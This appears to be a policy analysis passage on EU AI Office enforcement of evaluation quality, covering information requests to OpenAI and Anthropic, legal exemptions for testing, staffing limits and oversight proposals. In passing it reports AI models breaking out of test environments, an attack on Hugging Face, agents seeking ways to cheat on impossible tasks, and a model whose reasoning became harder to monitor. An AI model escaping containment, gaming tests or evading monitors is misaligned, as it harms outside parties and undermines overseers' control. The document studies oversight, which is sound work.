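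On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be the first formal step towards a possible fine, but would not be a finding that either company had broken the law.

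Only some of the known questions concern evaluation quality:

| Subject | Requests | Relevance to evaluation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft, and whether models can break out of their environment | August | Mostly security, though a model that escapes can also corrupt its test |
| Access for external evaluators | August | Direct, under Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 |
| Response to outsiders' safety recommendations | August | Partial: shows whether findings lead to changes |
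| Monitoring of use after release | August | Indirect: real use can confirm or contradict test results |
| Every breach of containment | October | Indirect: may reveal faulty test environments |
| Whether the breaches affected the EU | October | None |
| Changes to risk assessment, safety and security since the incidents | October | Partial: may include changes to evaluations |

These subjects do not include statistical power, contamination, grading or the effort put into elicitation. The requests may contain more detailed questions, but the public account suggests that the AI Office started with matters it can check fairly easily, such as evaluators' access, rather than much harder ones, such as whether 50 million tokens were enough for a hacking test.

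The October requests could still lead to questions about test design. METR found that many of the OpenAI agents that first looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, so anyone investigating the break-in would have good reason to ask who had checked the tasks. If the replies show that nobody had written reference solutions, the AI Office would have evidence of a problem with internal validity as well as security.

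### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers have argued that the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers.

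People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Two arguments could support that view. If a version of the same model was already on sale in the EU, the provider had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks, and the incident was important evidence about them. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An attack on an outside company has real-world effects, although the phrase seems meant for planned trials, not for laboratory tests that go wrong.

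The timing of the attack on Hugging Face is another difficulty, because it took place in July, before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The Commission might argue that it can penalise earlier conduct because the duties already applied to new models. But a fine would be easier to defend if it concerned a failure that continued after that date, such as leaving a risk assessment unchanged.

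The exemption probably matters less for evaluation quality than it first appears. Providers must assess a model's risks before they release it, so most of the relevant tests happen during development. If the exemption meant the AI Office could never examine those tests, the duty to evaluate in Article 55 would mean very little. The sensible reading is that the AI Office can examine earlier tests once the provider relies on them to put the model on the market.

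A provider could use a powerful model for its own research for a year without releasing it, and the AI Office might have no clear right to examine how the provider tested it. The Code counts a signatory's own use as use of the model, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the reach of the Act. A court may eventually have to decide how much of a company's daily use of a model counts as "research".

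### Reasons to think the AI Office can judge quality

The AI Office can demand the data it needs to recalculate a result, and the Commission can have someone repeat the test. Few outside evaluators have either right. The Office also gained some experience testing AI agents in the international network's joint exercise in 2025.

The AI Office can get information from people as well as documents. The Commission can interview a company's staff during investigations, McNeil reported, and the AI Office has a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. An employee may know that the team stopped a test early because the results were bad, a fact that a Model Report might leave out.

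The AI Office doesn't have to repeat every evaluation. Suppose a Model Report contains 20 evaluations, and five have a serious fault that a rerun would reveal. If the Office reruns three of the 20 at random, it has a 60% chance of picking at least one of the five. A provider that does not know which tests the Office will choose has a reason to do all of them properly.

The Office can also have the provider do much of the work. An official who suspects weak elicitation can ask the provider for a comparison with a stronger method instead of designing one. The official can also check the provider's settings against those in competitors' Model Reports.

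The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some reason to hope that providers might improve their evaluations before the AI Office has fined anyone. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties for the largest platforms taking effect, then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but the platforms began to take compliance more seriously. The comparison is imperfect, because the team that enforced the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of experience from competition cases.

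### Reasons to doubt it

The most obvious problem is the workload. Suppose that five companies each release three advanced models a year, and that 20 members of the safety unit can each spend 200 days a year on them. That gives about 267 person-days per model. If the Office needs 60 person-days to read a Model Report and follow it up, and a team of five needs 20 days to evaluate one risk, then reviewing the report and evaluating one risk takes 160 person-days, which is within the time available. Covering all four specified risks would take 460 person-days per model, far more than the Office has.

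Judging by these illustrative numbers, the AI Office can probably check only a sample of evaluations. Incidents would reduce the sample further, since the same experts have to assess the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office now also enforces the transparency rules and bans for some AI systems, including those that large providers build on their own models.

Providers may also release new models faster than the Office can evaluate them. If a Model Report comes 15 business days after launch, a formal request and reply take 30, and an evaluation takes 20, the result is ready 65 business days after launch. By then the provider may have released its next model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A late result would still be useful if the provider used the same method for the next model, but it would do little to help people who had already been using the first one.

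Expert disagreement could be a greater obstacle to enforcement than a lack of time or staff. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Intent or negligence is fairly easy to show if the provider cut off half of the instructions in a test and ignored the error. It is much harder to show if the provider chose one of two manipulation tests and respected researchers disagree about which is better. The AI Office may therefore be able to punish careless work without resolving the hardest questions about validity.

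Martino Lena argues that more experts would not fully solve this problem, because the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that providers largely write themselves. Under the Code, providers give justifications but have discretion over what counts as an adequate one. Better science can show how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but it can't determine how much help is acceptable or when a company has tested enough.

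OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difference between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An evaluator can measure how often a monitor misses bad behaviour, but whether to release a model despite that miss rate is partly a judgement about acceptable risk. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to be able to recognise such judgements.

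The AI Office could reduce its dependence on providers' definitions by issuing guidance that settles some of them, such as how to count refusals in a capability test. Until it does, the providers' definitions prevail in practice.

### A public taxonomy and EU teams inside the companies

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office own a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a provider has to make a value judgement. It could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. For each point, providers would state what they decided and the principle behind it. The Office would not prescribe the decisions, but could see which choices are common and which providers regularly differ from the rest.

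For elicitation, one entry might be the number of attempts a model gets at a hacking task. An official could then compare the companies' figures in minutes, instead of searching through differently organised reports, and ask the company with the lowest figure to explain it. The time saved would matter to a unit of about 40 people.

Martino Lena suggests including the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code, though the AI Office could draft a first version from public documents without waiting for providers. The taxonomy would need updating as new methods create new choices. Providers might also fill in each entry with a standard paragraph that their lawyers had approved. The taxonomy would make such evasions easier to compare, but the Office would still need experts to judge whether the stated reasons were good.

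Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier labs addresses a different weakness, the delay before officials hear about a test. The procedural regulation already allows employee-level access, but only for a particular evaluation, for a limited time, and once the conditions of Article 92 are met. A resident team could watch the provider choose its test tasks and ask about a failed run the same day.

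Staffing the proposal with four officials at each of five companies would take 20 people, about half of the safety unit as it stood before the summer's recruitment. These would be the people the Office most needs in Brussels to read Model Reports and plan reruns. With its present staff, the Office could try a resident team at one or two companies, perhaps starting with those whose models give it the most reason for concern.
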